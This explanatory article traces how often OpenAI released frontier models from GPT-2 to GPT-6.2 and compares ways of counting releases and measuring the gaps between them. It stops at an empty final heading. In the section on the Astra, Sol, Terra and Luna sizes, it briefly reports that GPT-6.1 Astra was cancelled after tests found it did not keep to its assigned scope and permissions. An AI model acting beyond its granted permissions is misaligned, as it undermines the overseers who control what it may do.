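# How often OpenAI releases frontier models: GPT-2 to GPT-5, the o-series and after

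## Which models OpenAI released, and when

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, makes the GPT series of language models and the chatbot ChatGPT, which runs on them. GPT-2 came out in 2019 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and by November 2026 the series had reached GPT-6.2. The gap between releases has shrunk from years to weeks, and forecasters sometimes treat that change as evidence of how fast AI is advancing. Judging that evidence first requires knowing what OpenAI released and on which day. This is hard to establish because OpenAI has shown models months before anyone could use them, opened a single model to different customers on different days, and sold several models under one number.

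### What a GPT model is

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". A transformer is a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. In pre-training, the long first stage of training, the network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, throughout an enormous body of text. Each wrong prediction slightly changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text plausibly, but it makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions, as text on the internet often does.

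Post-training fixes that. Developers train the base model further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, some process scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can repeat post-training from the same base model, so one expensive pre-training run can yield several products. Some products differ even less. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3 and takes longer over each answer.

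The o-series, which began in September 2024, used reinforcement learning for a different purpose. OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list of changes to its API (the service that lets programmers use its models in their own software), describes the first of these models as trained by reinforcement learning for complex reasoning. When a computer can check the final answer, as with a mathematics or programming problem, training can reward whatever working led to a correct result. The model learns to write out long working before it answers, including false starts and corrections. This makes it slower and more expensive per answer, but much better at hard problems.

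For about a year, OpenAI therefore sold two lines of models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 answered immediately, while o1 and its successors reasoned first, and users chose between them from a menu. GPT-5 merged the two lines into what OpenAI calls, in its release notes, "a single auto-switching system" that combines the best of its earlier models. At first the merger was partly packaging, because ChatGPT still had a quick variant, Instant, and a reasoning variant, Thinking, with a router that chose between them automatically. Programmers using the API set the amount of reasoning themselves. OpenAI has not released a higher-numbered o-model since o4-mini, which it removed from ChatGPT in February 2026.

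### The dates

The table covers OpenAI's main frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general ability available when they came out. "First announced" is the day OpenAI first described the model in a paper, post or broadcast, not counting loose remarks about future plans. "First usable" is the first day anyone outside OpenAI, other than pre-launch testers, could use it. From here on, "release" refers to this date. General availability, the day a model opens to all customers of a product or the API, sometimes comes later.

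| Model | First announced | First usable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 14 February 2019 (smallest version); 5 November 2019 (full model) |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 11 June 2020 (API, by invitation) |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 13 May 2024 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 |
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| o3-mini | 20 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 |
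| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 April 2025 (API); 14 May 2025 (ChatGPT) |
| o3 with o4-mini | 20 December 2024 (o3); 16 April 2025 (o4-mini) | 16 April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | Same week as release | 13 November 2025 (API) |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 (Codex); 24 February 2026 (API) |
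| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | Same week as release | 24 April 2026 (API) |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 (limited preview); 9 July 2026 (general) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 (in phases) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | 29 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 |

The dates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 are their API release dates, and ChatGPT subscribers may have had either model a day or so earlier. GPT-6.2 appears to have been the newest GPT release as of 5 December 2026.

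The twenty rows in the table are a selection of OpenAI's releases. OpenAI also released cheaper "mini" and "nano" versions, slower "pro" versions, two models with downloadable weights, and specialised models for images, speech and biology. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT in November 2022, came out during the long interval between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### GPT-2 to GPT-5

OpenAI built GPT-2 as a research model to show that a network trained only to predict text could summarise, translate and answer questions without separate training for each task. Its release can reasonably be dated to either February or November 2019. In February, OpenAI published the results in a paper and released the smallest version, which was much weaker than the largest and less than a tenth its size. It held the other versions back for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the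 full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November.

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Two weeks later OpenAI released the model through its first commercial product, the API, but only to invited developers. The API became generally available in November 2021, almost a year and a half later, when the company dropped the waiting list.

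GPT-4 was a general assistant that accepted images as well as text. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got it on the day of the announcement, while developers again joined a waiting list. Microsoft disclosed the same day that its Bing chatbot had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks. The table gives the day people could first use the model under its own name. GPT-4o, released a year later, handled text, images and sound in one network, and OpenAI presented it to developers as its fastest and most affordable flagship.

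The o-series had the longest gap between announcement and release. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a reasoning model for science, mathematics and programming, on 12 September 2024. It released the full o1 in ChatGPT on 5 December and in the API on 17 December, then widened API access again on 21 January 2025. The full o1 was a distinct product from o1-preview. For instance, developers could give it standing instructions, which o1-preview did not accept, and adjust how much reasoning it did.

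On 20 December 2024, a little over two weeks after the full o1 came out, OpenAI showed test results for o3 and o3-mini in a broadcast, but customers could not yet use either model. OpenAI released o3-mini, which it had tuned for science, mathematics and coding, at the end of January 2025. It released o3 on 16 April, together with o4-mini, a newer small model, for technical work and for reasoning about images. o3 took longer partly because OpenAI changed its plans. In February Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that it would fold o3 into GPT-5 and not sell it separately, but he reversed that decision in April. A chronology that dates models by announcement therefore puts o3 in December 2024, just after o1, rather than in April 2025, when it was released.

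OpenAI released two other models during the wait for o3, and the higher-numbered one came first. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 as a "research preview", was the largest chat model OpenAI had made. The company recommended it for creative work and for its grasp of what a user wanted. GPT-4.1 followed in April. It was a tool for programmers that was good at code and at following instructions, and it could take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API. ChatGPT users could not choose GPT-4.1 until a month after its release.

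OpenAI meant GPT-5 for every kind of task and made it the default for all logged-in ChatGPT users, including free ones. The rollout was gradual, and business and university customers got access slightly later.

### GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2

After GPT-5, OpenAI moved to point releases, such as GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Most are easy to date, but GPT-5.3 is harder because it never appeared as a single general model. OpenAI first released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it launched in its coding tool, Codex, on 5 February 2026 and opened to API customers on 24 February. A chat version, GPT-5.3 Instant, followed on 3 March, two days before GPT-5.4. The coding model fits the table better because OpenAI described it as the first to combine the training of its coding models with that of GPT-5.

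GPT-5.6 has two dates because OpenAI first released it to a restricted group. OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June and promised wider access (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who follows language models closely, quotes the company's explanation that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. The release date under the definition above is 26 June, though hardly anyone could have used the model that day.

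GPT-6 took longer to reach people, and in more steps. OpenAI first discussed the model, under the name Astra, on 7 August 2026. It told the news site Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities and would expand testing before any release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI later wrote in *GPT‑6 Astra* that its staff were using the model weeks before launch. The first outside users, on 3 September, were organisations in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved security teams early access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would follow "in the coming days", but OpenAI dates the API release to 3 September.

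Notebookcheck reported that Altman called the delayed rollout "messy" on 4 September, and that OpenAI compensated subscribers for each day they went without Astra. It also reported that subscribers with access who paid $100 a month could send the model 50 messages a week in the ordinary chat window.

Then, on 7 October, OpenAI announced "GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone" and began a worldwide rollout in ChatGPT. The listing for that announcement doesn't give the model's size, so it doesn't establish that free users got Astra that day. The strongest GPT-6 model was first used on 3 September, while the general public first got a model called GPT-6 on 7 October.

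### Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced the size names Sol, Terra and Luna, which replaced the older "mini" and "nano" labels. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol And New Model Family* explained that the number gives the generation and the name gives the level of capability. The names refer to the sun, the earth and the moon, which Altman offered as a metaphor for the models' relative size, according to the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp's *OpenAI⁠GPT-5.6ファミリーを限定プレビュー* (2026). Yu Bai, an OpenAI researcher, said that Terra and Luna were closer to the flagship than the old small models had been.

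GPT-6 introduced a level above Sol called Astra, Latin for "stars". Sol had been the best model in the GPT-5.6 generation but became the second-best in GPT-6. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes Astra as the most intelligent level, Sol as balancing intelligence against speed and cost, Terra as fast and efficient, and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. At launch, GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and GPT-6 Luna cost 10 cents.

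OpenAI does not update all sizes of a model at the same time. GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out on 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks after Astra, and GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol a week later. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October. OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but cancelled it after internal tests found that the model did not keep well enough to the scope and permissions it was given, as Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*. For a few weeks that autumn, the developer guide therefore listed GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra was the most capable of the four, though Sol and Terra had higher version numbers.

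OpenAI again released two of the sizes together for GPT-6.2. Astra and Sol came out on 17 November in Codex, the API and ChatGPT Work (the part of ChatGPT meant for professional tasks), according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). The table lists only Astra for that date because it is the stronger of the two. For GPT-6.1, the table has to list Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI ranked slightly below GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

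## How to count the releases and measure the gaps

To measure OpenAI's release pace, you have to decide which models count, choose one date for each, calculate the gaps between consecutive dates, and summarise those gaps. The first two choices largely determine the result, so two people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the pace.

The average gap depends on how many releases are counted, because it is the total time covered divided by the number of gaps, however the releases are spaced. GPT-6.2 came out 467 days after GPT-5. Counting nine releases in that time gives an average gap of 52 days, and counting seventeen gives 27. The median is the middle gap when the gaps are sorted by length. It is usually the better summary because one long wait hardly changes it, though it also depends on which releases are counted.

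### Whole-number generations

The strictest rule counts only the models that raise the main number.

| Step | Days between announcements | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 469 | 483 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 1,020 | 1,006 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 877 | 877 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 | 365 | 392 |

On either measure, the gaps first grew and then shrank. The early growth looks even steeper if we date GPT-2 from the release of its full model, because GPT-3 followed only 219 days later.

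The waits between GPT models were lengthening even in the years that people remembered as fast, so a long wait for GPT-5 was no sign that OpenAI had slowed down. Commenters on an online forum argued about this in early 2025, before GPT-5 was released. One felt that the company had raced from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and then slowed. Another replied with announcement dates. From GPT-1 in June 2018 to GPT-4, the waits had been 248, 469 and 1,020 days, each roughly double the one before. On that pattern GPT-5 was due in the autumn of 2028, but Altman had just said it was months away.

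The first commenter replied that if the time between steps kept doubling, the steps would soon be decades apart, which would itself be a drastic slowdown. A third person doubted that the coming product was a comparable step, because the earlier version numbers had been given to much larger pre-trained models, while this one would package technology that OpenAI already had.

Later releases broke the pattern. GPT-5 arrived after 877 days, when doubling implied about 2,000, and GPT-6 followed after only 392. Three waits had been too few to extrapolate from. The doubt about names has held up better, because OpenAI chooses which model gets each number. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article written soon after GPT-5 came out, pointed out that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3, the reasoning model it announced in December 2024, and that o3 would probably have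 seemed worthier of it. If o3 is counted as GPT-5, the last two gaps are 764 and 505 days instead of 877 and 392. The second gap is still shorter than the first, but by much less.

Measuring between general availability dates changes the pattern of gaps again. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to all developers in November 2021 and, according to its GPT-4 Turbo announcement, did the same for GPT-4 in July 2023. That gap was about 20 months and the next, to GPT-5, was about 25, so the gaps start to shorten only with GPT-6.

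### The best-known models

The common account that OpenAI's releases went from years apart to months apart is based on a looser list of the models people remember. On that list, the gaps after GPT-4 are 426 days to GPT-4o, then 122 to o1-preview, 168 to GPT-4.5, 46 to GPT-4.1, 2 to o3 and 113 to GPT-5. The median is about 118 days, which looks like a steep fall from the 1,006-day gap before GPT-4.

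Part of that fall comes from what people have forgotten. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also released InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 with ChatGPT, and GPT-4 Turbo.

InstructGPT was GPT-3 after further training on human feedback, which made it much better at following instructions. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, which is a good reason to count it as a release. The case against counting it is that the extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pre-training, and OpenAI described the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. Excluding InstructGPT on those grounds might also mean excluding some of the releases since GPT-5.

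InstructGPT is also hard to date. OpenAI made it the default in its API on 27 January 2022, 595 days after GPT-3's release, but customers had been using a beta for more than a year, and an early version was running in January 2021. If InstructGPT is dated from first use, the gap after GPT-3 was about seven months and the gap before ChatGPT was nearly two years.

GPT-3.5 has a similar problem. ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022 with a GPT-3.5 model. Developers had been using another GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-002, since earlier that year, but OpenAI didn't disclose until later that it belonged to a new series. A table in *Beyond Via* (2026), a study of how language models have affected academic writing, dates GPT-3.5 to 30 December 2022, probably by mistake for 30 November.

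OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which was more capable and cheaper than GPT-4, to developers on 6 November 2023 (Crouse, 2023, *OpenAI DevDay*). Counting it as a release splits the 426 days between GPT-4 and GPT-4o into gaps of 237 and 189 days.

If InstructGPT is dated to January 2022 and ChatGPT counts as the release of GPT-3.5, the average gap was 335 days from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 125 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and 52 across the nine numbered releases since. Without the forgotten models, those averages are 1,006, 146 and 52. The average gap therefore shrank sixfold on the fuller list and nineteenfold on the shorter one. On the fuller list, only 104 days separate ChatGPT from GPT-4, fewer than the 113 days between o3 and GPT-5 more than two years later.

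Another weakness of the well-known list is that it mixes different kinds of product. Dropping GPT-4.1, which was at first available only through the API, merges the 46-day gap before it and the 2-day gap after it into one of 48 days. More importantly, OpenAI was then running two lines of models side by side. The GPT line went 290 days from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, and the o-series went 216 days from o1-preview to o3. Combining them into one sequence makes two fairly slow lines look like one fast one. The two-day gap between GPT-4.1 and o3 reflects OpenAI's launch schedule in April 2025, not how long either model took to make.

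### Numbered releases since GPT-5

Version numbers make a more natural list after GPT-5 merged the lines. With one model counted for each new number, the gaps from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 are 98, 28, 56, 28, 49, 64, 69, 26 and 49 days, with a median of 49. These figures use the date of the limited preview for GPT-5.6 and 23 April 2026 for GPT-5.5, when paying ChatGPT subscribers got it, a day before the API did. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) gives the April date but puts the model "just six weeks" after GPT-5.4, when the gap was exactly seven weeks. At the GPT-5.5 launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged that there were now so many releases that people probably found it hard to tell them apart.

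Two of the nine, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, may not belong on the list. OpenAI's own descriptions support leaving both out. In its changelog, OpenAI called GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 its newest flagships and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 frontier models, while it presented GPT-6.1 Sol as a cheaper option than GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* uses the word "frontier" only for Astra when it introduces the pair. When OpenAI reported how much GPT-6.2 Astra had improved on a test of professional work, it compared the model with GPT-6 Astra, according to Rojas. Those two models were released 75 days apart.

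Without the two doubtful cases, the gaps are 98, 28, 84, 49, 64, 69 and 75 days, and the median rises to 69 days. If GPT-5.6 is counted from 9 July, when it became available to everyone, the median is 75 days. The typical wait for a better general model was therefore two to two and a half months, compared with seven weeks for a new version number.

A much broader rule counts every day OpenAI added a new numbered text model to the API. It includes the coding, "pro", "mini" and cheaper versions, and excludes only models reserved for approved security and biology users. The changelog shows sixteen such days after GPT-5, and GPT-6.2 brings the total to seventeen.

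| What counts, from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 | Number of gaps | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-number generations | 1 | 392 days |
| Strongest general models | 7 | 69 days |
| One model for each new number | 9 | 49 days |
| Every new numbered text model in the API | 17 | 22 days |

Even the last rule misses some changes. Between February and October 2026, OpenAI updated the ChatGPT model it offered to developers seven times without giving it a new version number, according to its changelog.

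All four rows cover the same fifteen months. For most purposes the second row is the fairest, since it follows the best model a customer could get, though the third is easier to apply because it needs no judgement about which models were flagships. The big change in pace had happened by the end of 2025, and neither list shows the gaps still shrinking. From GPT-5.4 onwards, the waits for a stronger general model lengthened slightly, from 49 days to 64, 69 and 75. If GPT-5.6 is dated to July, the waits are less even, at 49, 77, 56 and 75 days.

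Instead of measuring gaps, one can count the releases within a fixed period. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of how old the tested models are when research on them appears, distinguishes a model's age in days from the number and scale of the releases that have followed it. Two models of the same age can be out of date to very different degrees. OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-4 Turbo 200 days after GPT-4 came out, but 200 days after GPT-5.2 it had released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the preview of GPT-5.6.

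### Which day to use

The choice of date matters most when someone quotes a single gap. The gap from o1-preview to o3 is 99 days by announcement and 216 by release. People cited the first figure, as "three months", as a sign of very fast progress, but customers waited more than twice as long. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) dates o1 to December 2024 in its history of language models. Counting from the full o1's release on 5 December of that year makes the wait for o3's release 132 days. Combining the full o1's release with o3's announcement would give 15 days, but that compares two different kinds of event.

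The median of a longer list is much steadier. If every date from GPT-5 onwards is the day the model reached the API, the gaps become 98, 28, 75, 9, 50, 76, 56, 26 and 49 days. GPT-5.4 now follows GPT-5.3-Codex after 9 days instead of 28, because GPT-5.3-Codex reached the API late. The median only moves from 49 to 50 days. So for this period, the choice of models matters much more than the choice of dates.

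### Checking a claim about the pace

In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said that the cadence of releases appeared to be rising at Anthropic and OpenAI but at no other lab. *Plotting AI model release cadence* tested this by counting major frontier releases since the start of 2023, and found 13 for Anthropic, 11 for OpenAI, 8 for Google, 7 for Meta and 5 for DeepSeek. The table of OpenAI's main models has 14 rows for the same period, or 15 with the GPT-5.6 preview. Both totals are valid, but over three and a half years, 11 releases is one every 3.8 months and 14 is one every three. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI also disappears if the longer list is used for OpenAI and Anthropic's count is left unchanged.

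When GPT-6 Astra came out, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI's cadence had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. OpenAI's record partly supports this. The 64 days before GPT-5.6 and the 69 before GPT-6 were the longest gaps between numbered releases since GPT-5.1. Checking whether OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals would also require counting their models by the same rule. GPT-6.1 Sol came out 26 days after GPT-6, so if it counts as a full release, the slowdown may already have ended.

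The research group Epoch AI handled the problem well in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a study of whether AI had started improving faster. The group ran its analysis on two lists, one of models that had beaten all earlier ones and one of mainline numbered releases without minor variants. It also used daily versions of the data, including one designed so that more frequent releases would not by themselves look like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

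Few claims about release pace come with that much checking, so a reader has to supply it:

- Find out which models are on the list, and whether the same rule would have admitted InstructGPT or GPT-4 Turbo in the earlier years.
- Check that both ends of each gap are the same kind of event. An announcement at one end and a release at the other can give almost any answer.
- Separate product lines that ran side by side before reading anything into very short gaps.
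- Ask for the individual gaps and how many there are. One gap is an anecdote, and the time since the latest release is not yet a gap at all.
- Add or remove one doubtful model and recalculate. If the conclusion changes, it was a conclusion about that model.
- Where the claim compares companies, count all of them the same way.

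## How to judge why the gaps shortened

A good explanation of the faster pace has to fit its timing. From GPT-3 to GPT-5, OpenAI's whole-number generations came more than two years apart. The gaps between numbered releases had fallen to weeks by the end of 2025 and have not shrunk since. Observers have credited cheaper training methods, competition, a policy of releasing in small steps, shorter testing and help from AI itself. Several of these may have contributed, but OpenAI has not published the internal schedules that would show how much each did.

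### Training methods

The long early gaps follow from how much computing power each generation took to train. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), each whole-number GPT before GPT-5 used about 100 times the computing power of the last. The industry's largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years, close to the 1,006 days between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

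GPT-5 broke the pattern of hundredfold increases in compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that another such step would have needed about 10^27 calculations. Epoch AI's database entry for GPT-5 gives 6.6 × 10^25, about a fifteenth of that, though Epoch marks the figure as speculative. GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out five months earlier.

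Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training became a much better investment. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From about September 2024, the techniques behind reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers for GPT-4.5, tripling $200 million of pre-training would cost another $400 million, while tripling $2 million of post-training would cost another $4 million.

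The same techniques could also make a model cheaper without making it worse. With $2 million of the new post-training, $20 million of pre-training would give the performance that previously took $200 million, so the total would fall from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks. It also applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on all research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing models did not become cheaper overall.

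OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the training data, because larger models are slower and more expensive to post-train. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. This explanation was pieced together from outside OpenAI, which has not confirmed it.

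Cheaper post-training leads to more frequent releases because several products can share a base model. Developers can release a new version each time they extend the reinforcement learning, add new kinds of problem or specialise the model in code. OpenAI may have worked this way for more than a year. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* and AI News (2026) both reported that the April 2026 model was OpenAI's first since GPT-4.5 with a fully retrained base. If they are right, OpenAI made GPT-5 through GPT-5.4 without fully retraining a base. In an interview for Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman called GPT-5.5, then codenamed Spud, "a new base" and "a new pre-train", as quoted in *GPT 6*, an online chronology of the model. That confirms the base was new, but the claim that it was the first since GPT-4.5 comes only from the trade press.

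Reusing a base does not fully explain the shorter gaps, though, because a new base did not always mean a longer wait. GPT-5.5 came out 49 days after GPT-5.4, an ordinary gap by then, and GPT-6, which had its own large pre-training run, followed 133 days later. OpenAI was evidently preparing new bases while still releasing models made from old ones. That takes a lot of compute, and Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that data centre construction had continued while growth in training compute had slowed, which left more compute available relative to the size of each run.

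Epoch AI also predicted that the saving would not last. Post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and tripling it would then be expensive too. GPT-6 would therefore probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, and this prediction appears to have been correct. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a research vice president at OpenAI, called GPT-6 Astra the company's largest training run. Axios reported that the run used more than 100,000 specialised chips. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the chips ran, so outsiders can't tell whether the increase came close to the old factor of 100.

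OpenAI's choice of name also affected the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6, which would not appear in the record if the company had called Astra GPT-5.7. A press report quoted in *GPT 6* said that OpenAI had not yet decided between that name and GPT-6.

### How long o3 really took

When OpenAI showed o3 in December 2024, Jason Wei, then a researcher at the company, wrote that progress from o1 to o3 had taken only three months. Wei contrasted this with the pre-training era, when a new model came every one or two years, and expected the new pace to continue because reinforcement learning could bring gains without a new pre-training run.

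Commenters on an online forum objected that o1 was much older than its announcement. Rumours of a reasoning project at OpenAI, first called Q* and later Strawberry, had circulated since November 2023. OpenAI announced o1 after making it efficient enough to sell and setting up servers for it, but announced o3 while the model could still cost thousands of dollars per task. The gap between the two announcements is therefore shorter than it would have been if OpenAI had announced both models at the same stage of development.

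Another commenter asked why not count from announcement to announcement, since OpenAI is always working on something unannounced. That works only if both models had existed for about the same time when OpenAI announced them. Suppose o1 was nine months old at its announcement and o3 was one month old. The real interval would then be about eleven months, rather than the three months between announcements.

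Rumours are poor evidence of how good the early o1 was, so the true figure is unknown. Counting from release to release gives 216 days, or about seven months, and avoids much of the problem because both models were ready for customers when they were released. Wei's broader point still holds, since seven months is much shorter than the waits between GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Competition

A company that is far ahead is under less pressure to release its next model. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI found that the 17 models that led between then and June 2026 stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads was o1's, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two readings of this: GPT-4 was an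 outlier, and competition has become much fiercer since.

The seven-week figure is weaker evidence of competition than it seems, because the index ranks models, not companies. o1-mini led for 96 days before o1, also from OpenAI, replaced it. GPT-5 led for 61 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored half a point higher, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Any company that releases improved models more often will shorten its own models' leads, so using short leads to explain frequent releases is partly circular.

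OpenAI's response to being overtaken by a rival is more telling. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it scored about three points above OpenAI's best model on the index. In early December, news organisations reported that Sam Altman had declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and told them to focus on improving ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, 28 days after GPT-5.1, and scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason the model came out that week. The ten days between the memo and the release were too short to develop such a model, so the memo could have brought the release forward but not caused it.

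By the following spring, the main rival was Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, OpenAI executives had also called Anthropic's rise a "code red". OpenAI turned to business customers. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion. GPT-5.5 came out a week after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, even though OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro still outscored Opus 4.7 on Epoch's index. OpenAI seems to have worried more about losing customers than about losing first place on a general measure of ability.

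The main weakness of this explanation is the delay between GPT-4 losing its lead, in February 2024, and the start of OpenAI's run of frequent numbered releases, in November 2025. Competition gave OpenAI a reason to release sooner, but the company also needed better models, which depended on the new training methods.

### A policy of small steps

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in 2019, citing "concerns about malicious applications". By the time it released the model that November, it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

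Four years later the company argued for releasing models early. Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", because gradual change would give people and institutions time to adapt. AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most work as well as people can. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it had been cautious about GPT-2 because it expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. It had since come to expect a series of steadily more useful systems. On that view, holding back improvements to release them together is riskier than releasing each one when it is ready.

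It is hard to tell how much this policy affected the pace. Altman's essay appeared less than three weeks before GPT-4, and the next whole-number model, GPT-5, came 877 days later. The policy also suits a company that wants to sell new products, so it may justify a pace that OpenAI would have chosen anyway. Not all the steps have been small, either. Brockman called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", and Clark said that it improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than Sol had improved on its predecessor.

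### Testing time

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the safety report it published with the model, and released it about seven months later. In between, OpenAI tested the model for dangerous behaviour and refined it.

OpenAI has seldom said when training ended for later models, but other dates give some idea. Brockman was discussing GPT-5.5 publicly three weeks before its release, and Goldman reported that the Bank of New York had been testing it for some weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra's knowledge as running to April 2026, so training continued until at least then, which leaves at most about five months before the September release.

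The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that staff and outside testers had only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and was confident in its methods.

Shorter tests bring a model out sooner, but they don't necessarily make releases more frequent. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months and tests each one for seven months. Its releases are six months apart. If it cuts testing to one month, the next model comes out six months early, at the same time as the one before it, but later releases are again six months apart. Testing limits the pace only if the company has too few people or computers to test several models at once. At one release every seven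 weeks, testing each model for seven months would mean testing four or five at the same time, so shorter tests probably made the current pace easier to sustain.

### AI that helps to build AI

In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Engineers had used early versions to find faults in its training, manage its deployment and interpret test results. Franzen reported that, according to Clark, GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model for which earlier models played a major part in supervising the training. If AI does more of this work, OpenAI should be able to develop each model faster.

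Some outside evidence suggests that work has become faster. Epoch AI examined the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and found that the share of working days on which contributors completed very demanding pieces of work rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. But Codex is a product built around the models, so faster work on it doesn't necessarily mean faster training.

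The release dates offer little support. The gaps had fallen to weeks before GPT-5.3-Codex existed, and they did not shrink further as the contributors' output grew. OpenAI may instead have used the help to build larger models or test them more thoroughly in the same time. Release dates are also only an indirect signal of how much AI speeds up research. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) urge AI companies to measure this speedup internally, arguing that outsiders who try to infer it from indirect signals would get far less reliable answers.

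### What has slowed releases

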